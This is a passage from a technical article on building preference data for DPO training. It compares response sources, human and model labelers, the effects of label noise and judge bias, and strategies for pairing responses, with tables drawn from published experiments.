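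The team tested the method with the original Llama models. They trained a preference model on the pairs and then trained the policy with PPO, so the results don't show directly how well the pairs work with DPO. In a control experiment, the model relabeled the same pairs by judging the responses. GPT-4 then compared policies trained with each kind of label, and the table shows how often it preferred the policy whose labels came from the instructions.

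| Model that created the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| 30 billion parameters | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The smaller model's own judgments were much worse than labels set by the instructions. The labels' advantage almost vanished for the larger model, and it reversed for story outlines. Today's judge models are far stronger than either of those models, so there is less reason to avoid a judge than there was in 2023.

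An instruction also doesn't guarantee the result. A model asked for a harmful response may refuse, and one asked for a helpful response may make a mistake. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a version for DPO in which the model also scores the two responses, again using a pair of opposed prompts. The model may also almost never write the bad response without the bad instruction, in which case DPO trains it to avoid mistakes it rarely makes.

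*Tulu 3* uses a milder variation to teach models to follow precise instructions. GPT-4o relaxed one of a prompt's constraints so that a response to the new prompt would no longer satisfy the original, and that response became the rejected one for the original prompt. If a prompt asked for exactly three bullet points, for example, the rejected response might have five but otherwise be good. Training on nearly 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test. Similar datasets for mathematics and code did not improve the skills they targeted.

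### A reference answer against the model's own attempt

On long tasks, a small model may not produce any attempt good enough to use as the chosen response. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer financial questions by calling data tools. They had frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produce reference attempts. They fine-tuned each smaller model on some of these, then had it attempt the remaining questions. If a comparison using the benchmark's scoring rules favored the reference, they used it as the chosen response and the smaller model's attempt as the rejected one.

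| | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer quality (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| Attempts that ended without an answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

DPO helped the larger model and slightly harmed the smaller one, which Cao and colleagues attribute to capacity. After DPO, the smaller model made more tool calls, many of them to the wrong tools, and often filled its context before reaching an answer. The larger model chose tools more accurately. But it also had more to gain from learning to finish, because after SFT it had failed to reach an answer in almost half of its attempts. With only two models, the experiment can't separate the effect of capacity from that of having more room to improve.

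These pairs resemble the ones that did worst for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, since each combines a stronger model's independent work with that of the model being trained. They may have worked better at 32 billion parameters because Cao and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on similar reference attempts, which would have made the chosen responses more probable and reduced differences in style. Rafailov and colleagues recommended the same kind of preparation in 2023.

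### Closeness, cost and the need for a stronger model

The methods differ most in whether they need a stronger model to write responses, only to judge them, or not at all.

| Source of the responses | Closeness to the trained model | Work for each prompt | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of other models | Low | Four responses and their scores, or none if the dataset is public | Usually writes and judges |
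| Pool plus the trained model | Medium; the model writes one side of some pairs | Four responses and their scores | Usually writes and judges |
| The trained model only | High | Four responses and their scores | Judges |
| Rejection sampling | High, but tilted toward high rewards | 64 responses and their scores, for four pairs | Not needed, but requires a trained reward model |
| Revision | High for the rejected side, fairly high for the chosen side | One response and one revision | Writes |
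| Opposed prompts | Medium; the model writes both sides under altered prompts | Two responses, no scores | Not needed |
| Reference against own attempt | High for the rejected side, low for the chosen side | One reference, one attempt and one comparison | Writes |

The number of responses is only a rough guide to cost. Four short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model may cost less than one long attempt by a frontier model at a research task. A public dataset is cheapest, because its creators have already paid for the responses and labels.

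For a small model, it often makes sense to take the chosen responses from a stronger model, especially if the small model's own samples are rarely good. Developers can first run SFT on the stronger model's responses, so that the small model is reasonably likely to write something similar before DPO begins. No better model exists to write the chosen responses for the most capable models, so their developers have to find good answers among the model's own samples, or use people, tools or extra computation to improve them.

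The evidence favors including the model's own responses in the pairs once it can produce good answers some of the time. *Tulu 3*, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, and the dialogue experiments with rejection sampling all support this, although some of these comparisons also changed the labels or prompts.

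## Who or what decides which response is better, and does that stand for human preference?

Swapping the labels on a preference pair reverses what DPO learns from it, so good responses are of little use with bad labels. Developers get labels from people, judge models, trained reward models and automatic checks.

### People

Human labels are the most direct evidence of human preference, but they are expensive, and quick ones may add little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators check existing preference pairs under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of results. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good response to each prompt would need, the gain was 1.1 points.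 When they could also use search engines, run code and consult frontier models, the gain was 3.2 points, so the best "human" labels in this experiment involved help from models.

People also disagree with each other, and how often depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two annotators judging whether a response broke a particular rule agreed 88.9% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time.

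Many disagreements between annotators are about whether either response is better. Five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other preferred one answer. DPO's standard loss has no label for a tie, so if a developer forces a choice, the dataset records a near-tie the same way as a clear win.

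### Judge models

A judge model compares or scores responses according to a prompt, which usually contains a rubric. It costs far less than a person and needs no separate training, but elaborate judging can still be expensive. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested methods in which several models discuss each item over more than ten rounds, and running these methods with frontier models on the full benchmark would have cost too much.

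*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published figures from 2023 and early 2024 on how often labels differ from a trusted reference, such as expert judgments.

| Labeler | Share of labels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 19–37% on MT-Bench conversations |
| Judge models | 15–34% on MT-Bench, 22% on Reddit summaries, 28–30% on Anthropic's dialogues, about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data |
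| Reward models | 21–27% on Reddit summaries, 35–37% on Meta's data |

Judges therefore made about as many "errors" as crowd workers did. Newer comparisons give similar or better figures. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared responses written by AI caregiver agents, and its judge matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3% of 400 pairs.

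A judge that is no more reliable than a person can look better if it is compared with a majority vote while people are compared with each other. Suppose each person independently gives the more popular answer 75% of the time. Two people then agree 62.5% of the time, but a judge as reliable as one person agrees with the majority of three people 67% of the time, because the majority vote cancels some mistakes. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against this comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found that it often made judges appear to match or surpass people when the people disagreed.

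A fairer test compares the judge and one person against the same group of other people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports this test for persuasiveness, where the judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. The judge did at least as well as the person it replaced in 84.1% of comparisons. Judges can therefore predict a group's opinion as well as a typical member of the group, at least on some tasks.

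Model judges do less well when the better answer depends on facts they don't know. JudgeBench is a benchmark of difficult response pairs, most of which have an objectively better answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that GPT-4o picked the better response in 59.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, reached 86.2% overall and 100% on code, but only 67.5% on knowledge questions. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones know more, but a model still can't reliably judge an answer that depends on facts it doesn't know.

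### Reward models

A trained reward model costs even less per label because it only has to process each response once and can be small. The largest *Skywork-Reward-V2* model, for example, has 8 billion parameters. But somebody has to supply the comparisons used to train a reward model.

On a benchmark of human choices, open reward models from 2024 picked the same response as people 59% to 64% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did so 67.7% of the time, and the best *Skywork-Reward-V2* model did so 79.8% of the time.

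DPO's loss doesn't use a separate reward model, but developers often still use a model to label the preference pairs before training. This can be a reward model trained to score responses or a judge model prompted to do the same job. Either way, the model's mistakes enter the dataset as labels, and DPO learns them.

### Automatic checks

For mathematics and code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Each check takes almost no effort once someone has supplied the solution or written the tests, and it is not biased toward long or polite answers. The check can still be wrong, since faulty code may pass an incomplete set of tests and a wrong argument may end in the right number.

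An automatic check measures correctness, so its agreement with human preference isn't a meaningful measure of how good the check is. People may prefer the clearer of two correct proofs, or even a pleasant wrong answer to a curt correct one. A check also can't rank two correct answers, or two responses to a request that has no correct answer, such as a condolence letter.

### What wrong labels do

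Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The labels then favor A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, and the gap that DPO fits falls to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

| People who prefer A | True reward gap | Labels that favor A after 20% flips | Gap DPO fits |
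|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Random flips shrink strong preferences the most. At this rate, no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, so DPO can hardly distinguish a serious mistake from a moderate one. But A still ranks higher in every row, and with enough data DPO will recover the right order as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

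Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, which makes mislabeling more harmful. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly according to their labels. As the policy learns the pattern most labels follow, these are increasingly the mislabeled pairs.

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured the effect of wrong labels in 2024. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the correct labels, and a 770-million-parameter policy wrote the responses. The team corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, trained the policy with DPO and compared it with the SFT model. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong but harmed it at 50%, when the labels contained no information. Raising beta didn't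 reduce the harm from wrong labels.

Other experiments found a gentler decline. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task fell from 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped to 79.6% with 30%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the trained model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40%.

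If developers know the flip rate ε, they can correct the loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced this correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

[(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the DPO loss and its first argument is the response treated as better. With ε = 0.2, the loss counts the recorded order 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite order. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the opposite-order terms cancel and leave the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. In practice, however, developers rarely know the rate.

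*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead uses the policy's own margin to estimate during training whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. With 30% of labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way produced responses that beat those of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels in 61.9% of comparisons, while the loss correction with a fixed rate won only 26.9%. The test had only 80 prompts. The method also won 66.9% of comparisons with no added flips, so repairing the flips can't explain the whole advantage. In another test with 20% of labels corrupted, its estimates were useful but far from reliable, giving a randomly chosen flipped pair a higher suspicion score than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

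All of these corrections work best on errors unrelated to the content of the responses, but a single judge's errors often depend on that content.

### How a judge's taste passes into the model

Suppose a judge adds 1 point of reward to whichever response is longer. If the shorter response is actually better by 0.5 points, people prefer it 62% of the time, but the judge prefers it only 38% of the time. Training DPO on more labels from this judge makes it learn the wrong order more reliably.

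DPO trains on every difference between the two responses, including length, even when length was irrelevant to the choice. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024) reports that models trained with DPO exploit shortcuts such as length and style, much as models trained with RLHF do.

Trained reward models have such biases too. RM-Bench tests them on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and varies the style. The more elaborate style belongs to the correct response in the easy version and to the incorrect one in the hard version. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, an older 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct response 88.9% of the time in the easy version and 42.1% in the hard one, which is worse than chance. The newest 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.6% and 93.5%, so careful data can remove most of this bias.

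*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes two other biases. Judges often favor a response because of its position in the prompt, and they tend to favor text they generated. Later research linked the second bias to how familiar the text is to the judge, so it can extend to other models' text.

Position bias is easy to handle by putting the responses in random order. This turns the bias into random noise, which weakens the preference without reversing it. Shuffling doesn't remove a judge's bias toward its own style, because the style stays with the response. A pool that includes the judge's own answers, as UltraFeedback's did with GPT-4, may therefore teach the model to treat the judge's style as quality.

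Some biases are specific to one criterion. In the drug discovery evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human majority on completeness in seven cases and was stricter in all of them. It graded answers against the exact wording of the evaluation material, while people considered whether an answer was useful in practice. The sample was only 30 questions, but a model trained with DPO can learn a consistent difference like this.

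Testing the trained model with the same judge that labeled its training data, or a similar one, can make the judge's biases look like improvements. If a judge favors long answers, for example, training on its labels makes the model write longer answers, which the same judge then scores higher.

Cho and colleagues' results show how much a score can depend on the judge. They ran most of their tests with a *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward model, then repeated some with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude as the judge, their method still came first, but their 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against ordinary DPO on the same 80-prompt benchmark was 61.3%, down from 76.9% with the reward model.

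Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because judges can share a bias. In *MindTailor* (2026), each pair of the three judges, all from different developers, agreed on 82% to 91% of the comparisons in which neither called a tie. For comparison, the paper cites 81% agreement between people in an earlier study of other conversations. High agreement between judges may mean that they are right or that they share a bias, and only people outside the labeling process can determine which.

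### Human and synthetic datasets compared

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested whether training on human labels produces better models. They trained the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, with DPO on each of 14 public datasets and evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
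|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
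| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Synthetic preference data performed best. Averaging separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness also worked better than asking for one overall score. HelpSteer, in which people scored such qualities separately, performed nearly as well as a human-labeled dataset 17 times its size.

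The data mattered more than the algorithm. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across datasets, while PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on the same data.

Ivison and colleagues separated the effect of UltraFeedback's labels from that of its responses by dividing the responses into three groups, written by the strongest, middling and weakest models. Training on 10,000 prompts from each group gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The strength of the models that wrote the responses made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-4's labels were the valuable part of the dataset.

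The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 labels are better than human ones in general. The two AlpacaFarm datasets are the closest match. Their scores differ by only 0.7 points, and the GPT-4 dataset has twice as many pairs. GPT-4 also judged some of the benchmarks, which may have favored models trained on its labels.

Chatbot Arena's poor result comes entirely from the safety category. Without it, the 2024 data gives an average of 50.2, slightly above the SFT model's 49.8. The volunteers were expressing real human preferences, but they apparently preferred answers that the safety benchmarks penalize.

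*Skywork-Reward-V2* found a different result a year later. Its developers started with a reward model and added public preference pairs filtered in several ways. Filtering by judge models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar pairs that people had already labeled gained 0.9 points over unguided judging. The experiment measured reward models instead of policies trained with DPO, and its human annotators could use search engines and frontier models. The two results are compatible if a good judge model is better than a hurried person but worse than a careful person with good tools.

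### Sending the difficult pairs to people

Careful human labeling is too expensive to use on every pair, so some developers use people only where the judge is likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find those pairs.

GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The team then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. Agreement is high on pairs that follow the usual pattern and low or negative on the rest. The team automatically flips the labels the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label pairs from the next part of the ranking. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trusted GPT-4o labels, then repeats the process. The last reward model relabels the full dataset for DPO.

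On Anthropic's dialogues, this raised label accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with humans labeling 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, labeling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At one minute per comparison, labeling 6% of the 161,000 dialogues would take about 160 hours, compared with 2,700 hours for all of them.

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting responses with those of the SFT model. The team chose a judge from another company because GPT-4o had supplied the labels.

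| Labels | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues also used the labels behind the last row as the ground truth. To make them, they trained a reward model on the original human labels, then flipped the ones that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Whenever the method called for a human label, they supplied one of these instead of asking a new person. The flipping made the "human" labels more predictable, which probably made them easier for another reward model to recover, so 6% might not be enough with real annotators.

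The first two rows don't depend on this correction. In Claude's evaluation, models trained on the original human labels and on GPT-4o's labels were almost equally good. Correcting the human labels with a reward model helped more than switching between people and GPT-4o, which suggests that consistent labels matter as much as who provides them.

### Labels that teach the wrong lesson about safety

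Plausible preference labels can still teach a model the wrong thing. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models, released in 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on preference pairs built from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They varied the source of the responses and the labeling method, then sent each model 100 harmful requests.

They measured safety in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The second, simpler measure was a count of responses without a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the published results.

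| Pair | How the label was set | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's chosen response and the model's own | The dataset's response always wins | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response and the model's own | GPT-4o always wins | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
| Best and worst from eleven models, some much stronger | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
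| Original human-labeled pairs | People | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | Reward model | 14% | 54% |

Labeling GPT-4o's response as preferred in every pair worked badly, even though GPT-4o was safer than the models being trained. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's own almost perfectly, and DPO's loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model could fit the labels by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning when to refuse. Matching the lengths of the two responses, removing odd formatting and pairing equally relevant responses didn't solve the problem, so the differences that set them apart were subtler.

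On general benchmarks, the same methods all performed about equally well. A developer who tested only those would not have noticed the difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own responses. The clearest evidence is the comparison between the model's own responses and those from the pool of eleven models, since a reward model set the labels in both cases. The ranking of these two methods depends on the measure. Using the model's own responses gives a lower failure rate on GPT-4o's scores (14% versus 22%), but using the pool gives a lower rate on the keyword measure (36% versus 54%). GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because the keyword measure counts a safe answer without a stock apology as a failure. On both measures, the worst method is to pair an outside response with the model's own and always prefer the outside one.

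### Human preferences, or a judge's picture of them?

The best argument that such a model has learned human preferences starts with the fact that a good judge can predict what a group of people will prefer about as well as another person can. A hurried annotator's label is also an imperfect sign of what people in general want, and models trained on GPT-4o's labels were as good as those trained on the original human labels. In the earlier summarization experiment with rejection sampling, people chose the policy trained on a reward model's labels more than twice as often as the one trained on human labels.

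The strongest argument against treating a judge's labels as human preference is that DPO learns from the labels, whatever they measure. Individual quirks partly cancel when many people label a dataset, but a single judge brings the same quirk to every pair. An agreement rate of 80% doesn't show whether the errors in the other 20% are random or lean the same way. DPO can still learn the right order from labels with random errors, but if the errors all favor longer answers, it learns to write longer answers. The developer also supplies the rubric, so the labels partly reflect what the developer thinks people ought to prefer.

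The second view describes the training more accurately, because the model learns the judge's estimate of human preferences. When one response is clearly better, that estimate is close enough to human opinion that replacing the judge with people would change little. It is least reliable when people disagree, when the judge lacks the knowledge to decide, and when the response with the more appealing style is the worse one. Human labels don't remove the difficulty, as Chatbot Arena shows, because a developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should learn.

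## Which two responses should be paired?

Even with perfect labels, what a model learns depends on which two responses to a prompt are paired. A common choice, which the LLM-jp-4 team made, is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This gives both the best available chosen response and the widest score gap, so results from this pairing don't show which of the two helps.

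Two studies from 2025 give different answers. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO learns mainly from the quality of the chosen response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a clear difference in quality between the two responses can be enough, even if the model being trained already writes better responses than either. The answer affects the resources needed to build the data, because good chosen responses require a strong model or many samples, while two small models of unequal ability can produce responses that clearly differ in quality.

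### What DPO's solution looks like in terms of the data

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes DPO's loss directly from the dataset, without assuming the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π_w(y | x) be the probability that the chosen response to prompt x is y, and π_l(y | x) the probability that the rejected response is y. They assume the chosen and rejected responses are independent, as they would be if one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones.

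The result follows from comparing any two responses, y and z. The dataset has y chosen over z in proportion to π_w(y) · π_l(z), and z chosen over y in proportion to π_w(z) · π_l(y). The odds in favor of y are therefore

[π_w(y) / π_l(y)] / [π_w(z) / π_l(z)].

DPO fits the logarithm of these odds with the difference between the two implicit rewards. The implicit reward of each response must then equal log (π_w / π_l), up to a constant for the prompt. Since the implicit reward is also β log (π / π_ref), solving for the policy gives

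π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β),

where ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their total. Pairing the best sample with the worst breaks the independence assumption, because the rejected response can then never outscore the chosen one. The formula is only a rough guide in that case.

In this example there are three possible responses, the third is the best, and beta is 1.

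| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| DPO's solution | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A model that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would give the third response 50% of the time. DPO's solution gives it 68% of the time, because it is common among the chosen responses and rare among the rejected ones.

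If the reference model had written the rejected responses, the ratios would be 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and DPO's solution would match the chosen responses exactly, but only if beta is 1. Pan and colleagues point to this case when they argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. But their experiments use a beta of 0.1, which raises each ratio to the tenth power and gives the third response more than 99.9% of the probability.

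They also use the formula to argue that the rejected responses often matter less. Suppose 1% of the chosen responses contain a particular mistake. If 20% of the rejected responses contain it, the ratio is 0.05, and if 40% do, it is 0.025. Either way, DPO nearly eliminates the mistake. This argument applies to responses that are rare among the chosen ones. For a good response, halving its share of the rejected responses raises the ratio as much as doubling its share of the chosen ones, so the formula is consistent with both positions.

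### The evidence for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues tested their view on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model that the Tulu 3 team used as the starting point for preference training in 2024. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they gathered responses from several sources, scored them with a reward model and ranked five of them from best to worst. They then trained the model with DPO on different pairings of these responses. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare responses with a baseline model's and corrects the score for length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

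| Chosen | Rejected | Average reward, chosen | Average reward, rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Making the rejected response worse, from high to worst, added only 2.9, although its reward changed by more. The best-over-high pairs, which had better chosen responses, did 6.9 points better than the medium-over-worst pairs, even though their reward gap was smaller (2.3 versus 4.4).

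Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one also widens the gap between them, so the team built six more datasets to separate the two effects. When they kept the gap nearly constant, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. When they kept the chosen responses and widened the gap by changing the rejected ones, scores rose by 1.4 and 0.8 points. The reward changed by a similar amount in all four comparisons. Per point of reward, better chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points to the score, and a wider gap added less than 1.

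Pan and colleagues also report gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from a wider gap at what they call constant chosen quality. But in those two comparisons, the chosen responses in the wider-gap pairs also had higher rewards, by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the smaller gains, not these, isolate the effect of the gap.

### When DPO turns into fine-tuning

A further theorem by Pan and colleagues covers a partly online setup. The chosen responses stay fixed, while the current policy writes a new rejected response at every step. They prove that for a small beta, DPO's gradient is then approximately

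(β/2) · ∇[SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)].

When the rejected responses are the policy's own samples and beta is small, they have almost no net effect. A small beta keeps the margins small, so every pair has a weight close to one half. DPO therefore lowers the log-probability of these samples with nearly equal weight, whatever their quality. On average these updates cancel, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. The updates that raise the probability of the chosen responses remain, so training amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a light penalty for drifting from the reference model.

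The experimental results were consistent with this. The model scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses and 37.6% after DPO with fresh rejected responses. On four other benchmarks, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

DPO on the fixed best-over-worst pairs scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so imitating the chosen responses alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. Their quality probably mattered most because they were far better than what the model wrote before training. The rejected responses still helped on other tests, where DPO on the fixed pairs beat fine-tuning by about 3 points on general knowledge and instruction following and by 5 on truthfulness.

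The model's own responses were useful in smaller amounts. Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model for 10% of the prompts and put the best one into the pair. When the chosen responses were strong, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and doing this for 20% of the prompts gave 39.2%. When the chosen responses were weaker, the gain was at most 1.9 points.

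They describe the new responses as rejected ones. But in their published algorithm, a new response that scores higher than the old chosen response replaces it, so some of the benefit may come from better chosen responses. Truthfulness fell by about 2 points in the runs with strong chosen responses.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write. They began with an easily counted quality, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote 5.9 such sections on average, and they trained it on responses with only two or three.

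| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's number of sections toward the number in the data. DPO learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses and kept adding sections until nearly every word became a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk, because the pairs favored more sections without setting a limit. The lack of a limit does no harm when the pairs differ in correctness, but it can ruin the result when they differ in length or formatting.

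The effect also appeared with ordinary data, though on a much smaller scale. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

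Their main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used, and the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data. A small model wrote every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one, so no judge was needed.

| Preference data for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
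| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Averaged over 11 benchmarks, pairs from the two small Qwen models worked as well as the original data, for which the Tulu 3 team used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. When GPT-4o scored both sets of chosen responses from 1 to 5, the original ones averaged 4.44 and the small model's averaged 3.98.

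Always preferring the larger model's response mislabels some pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. Training with GPT-4o's labels instead averaged 62.9, so the wrong labels did no visible harm. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it matched the developers' preference data (55.0 against 54.8).

Qwen 2.5 3B is "weak" in that its average score is about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT's, but it is much better at competition math. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and Tülu-3-8B-SFT scores 31.2. Part of the trained model's improvement on MATH, to 42.6, may therefore come from learning from a model that is better at math. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence. Llama 3.2 3B solves 75.7% of the school math problems in GSM8K, slightly fewer than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 76.0%, but DPO on its responses raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score to 81.5%.

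### How large a gap, and when it fails

Geng and colleagues tested how much the size of the gap matters by building a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the 5-point scale, and then leveled off. The original Tulu 3 data followed the same curve. Pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model is much weaker than the one being trained.

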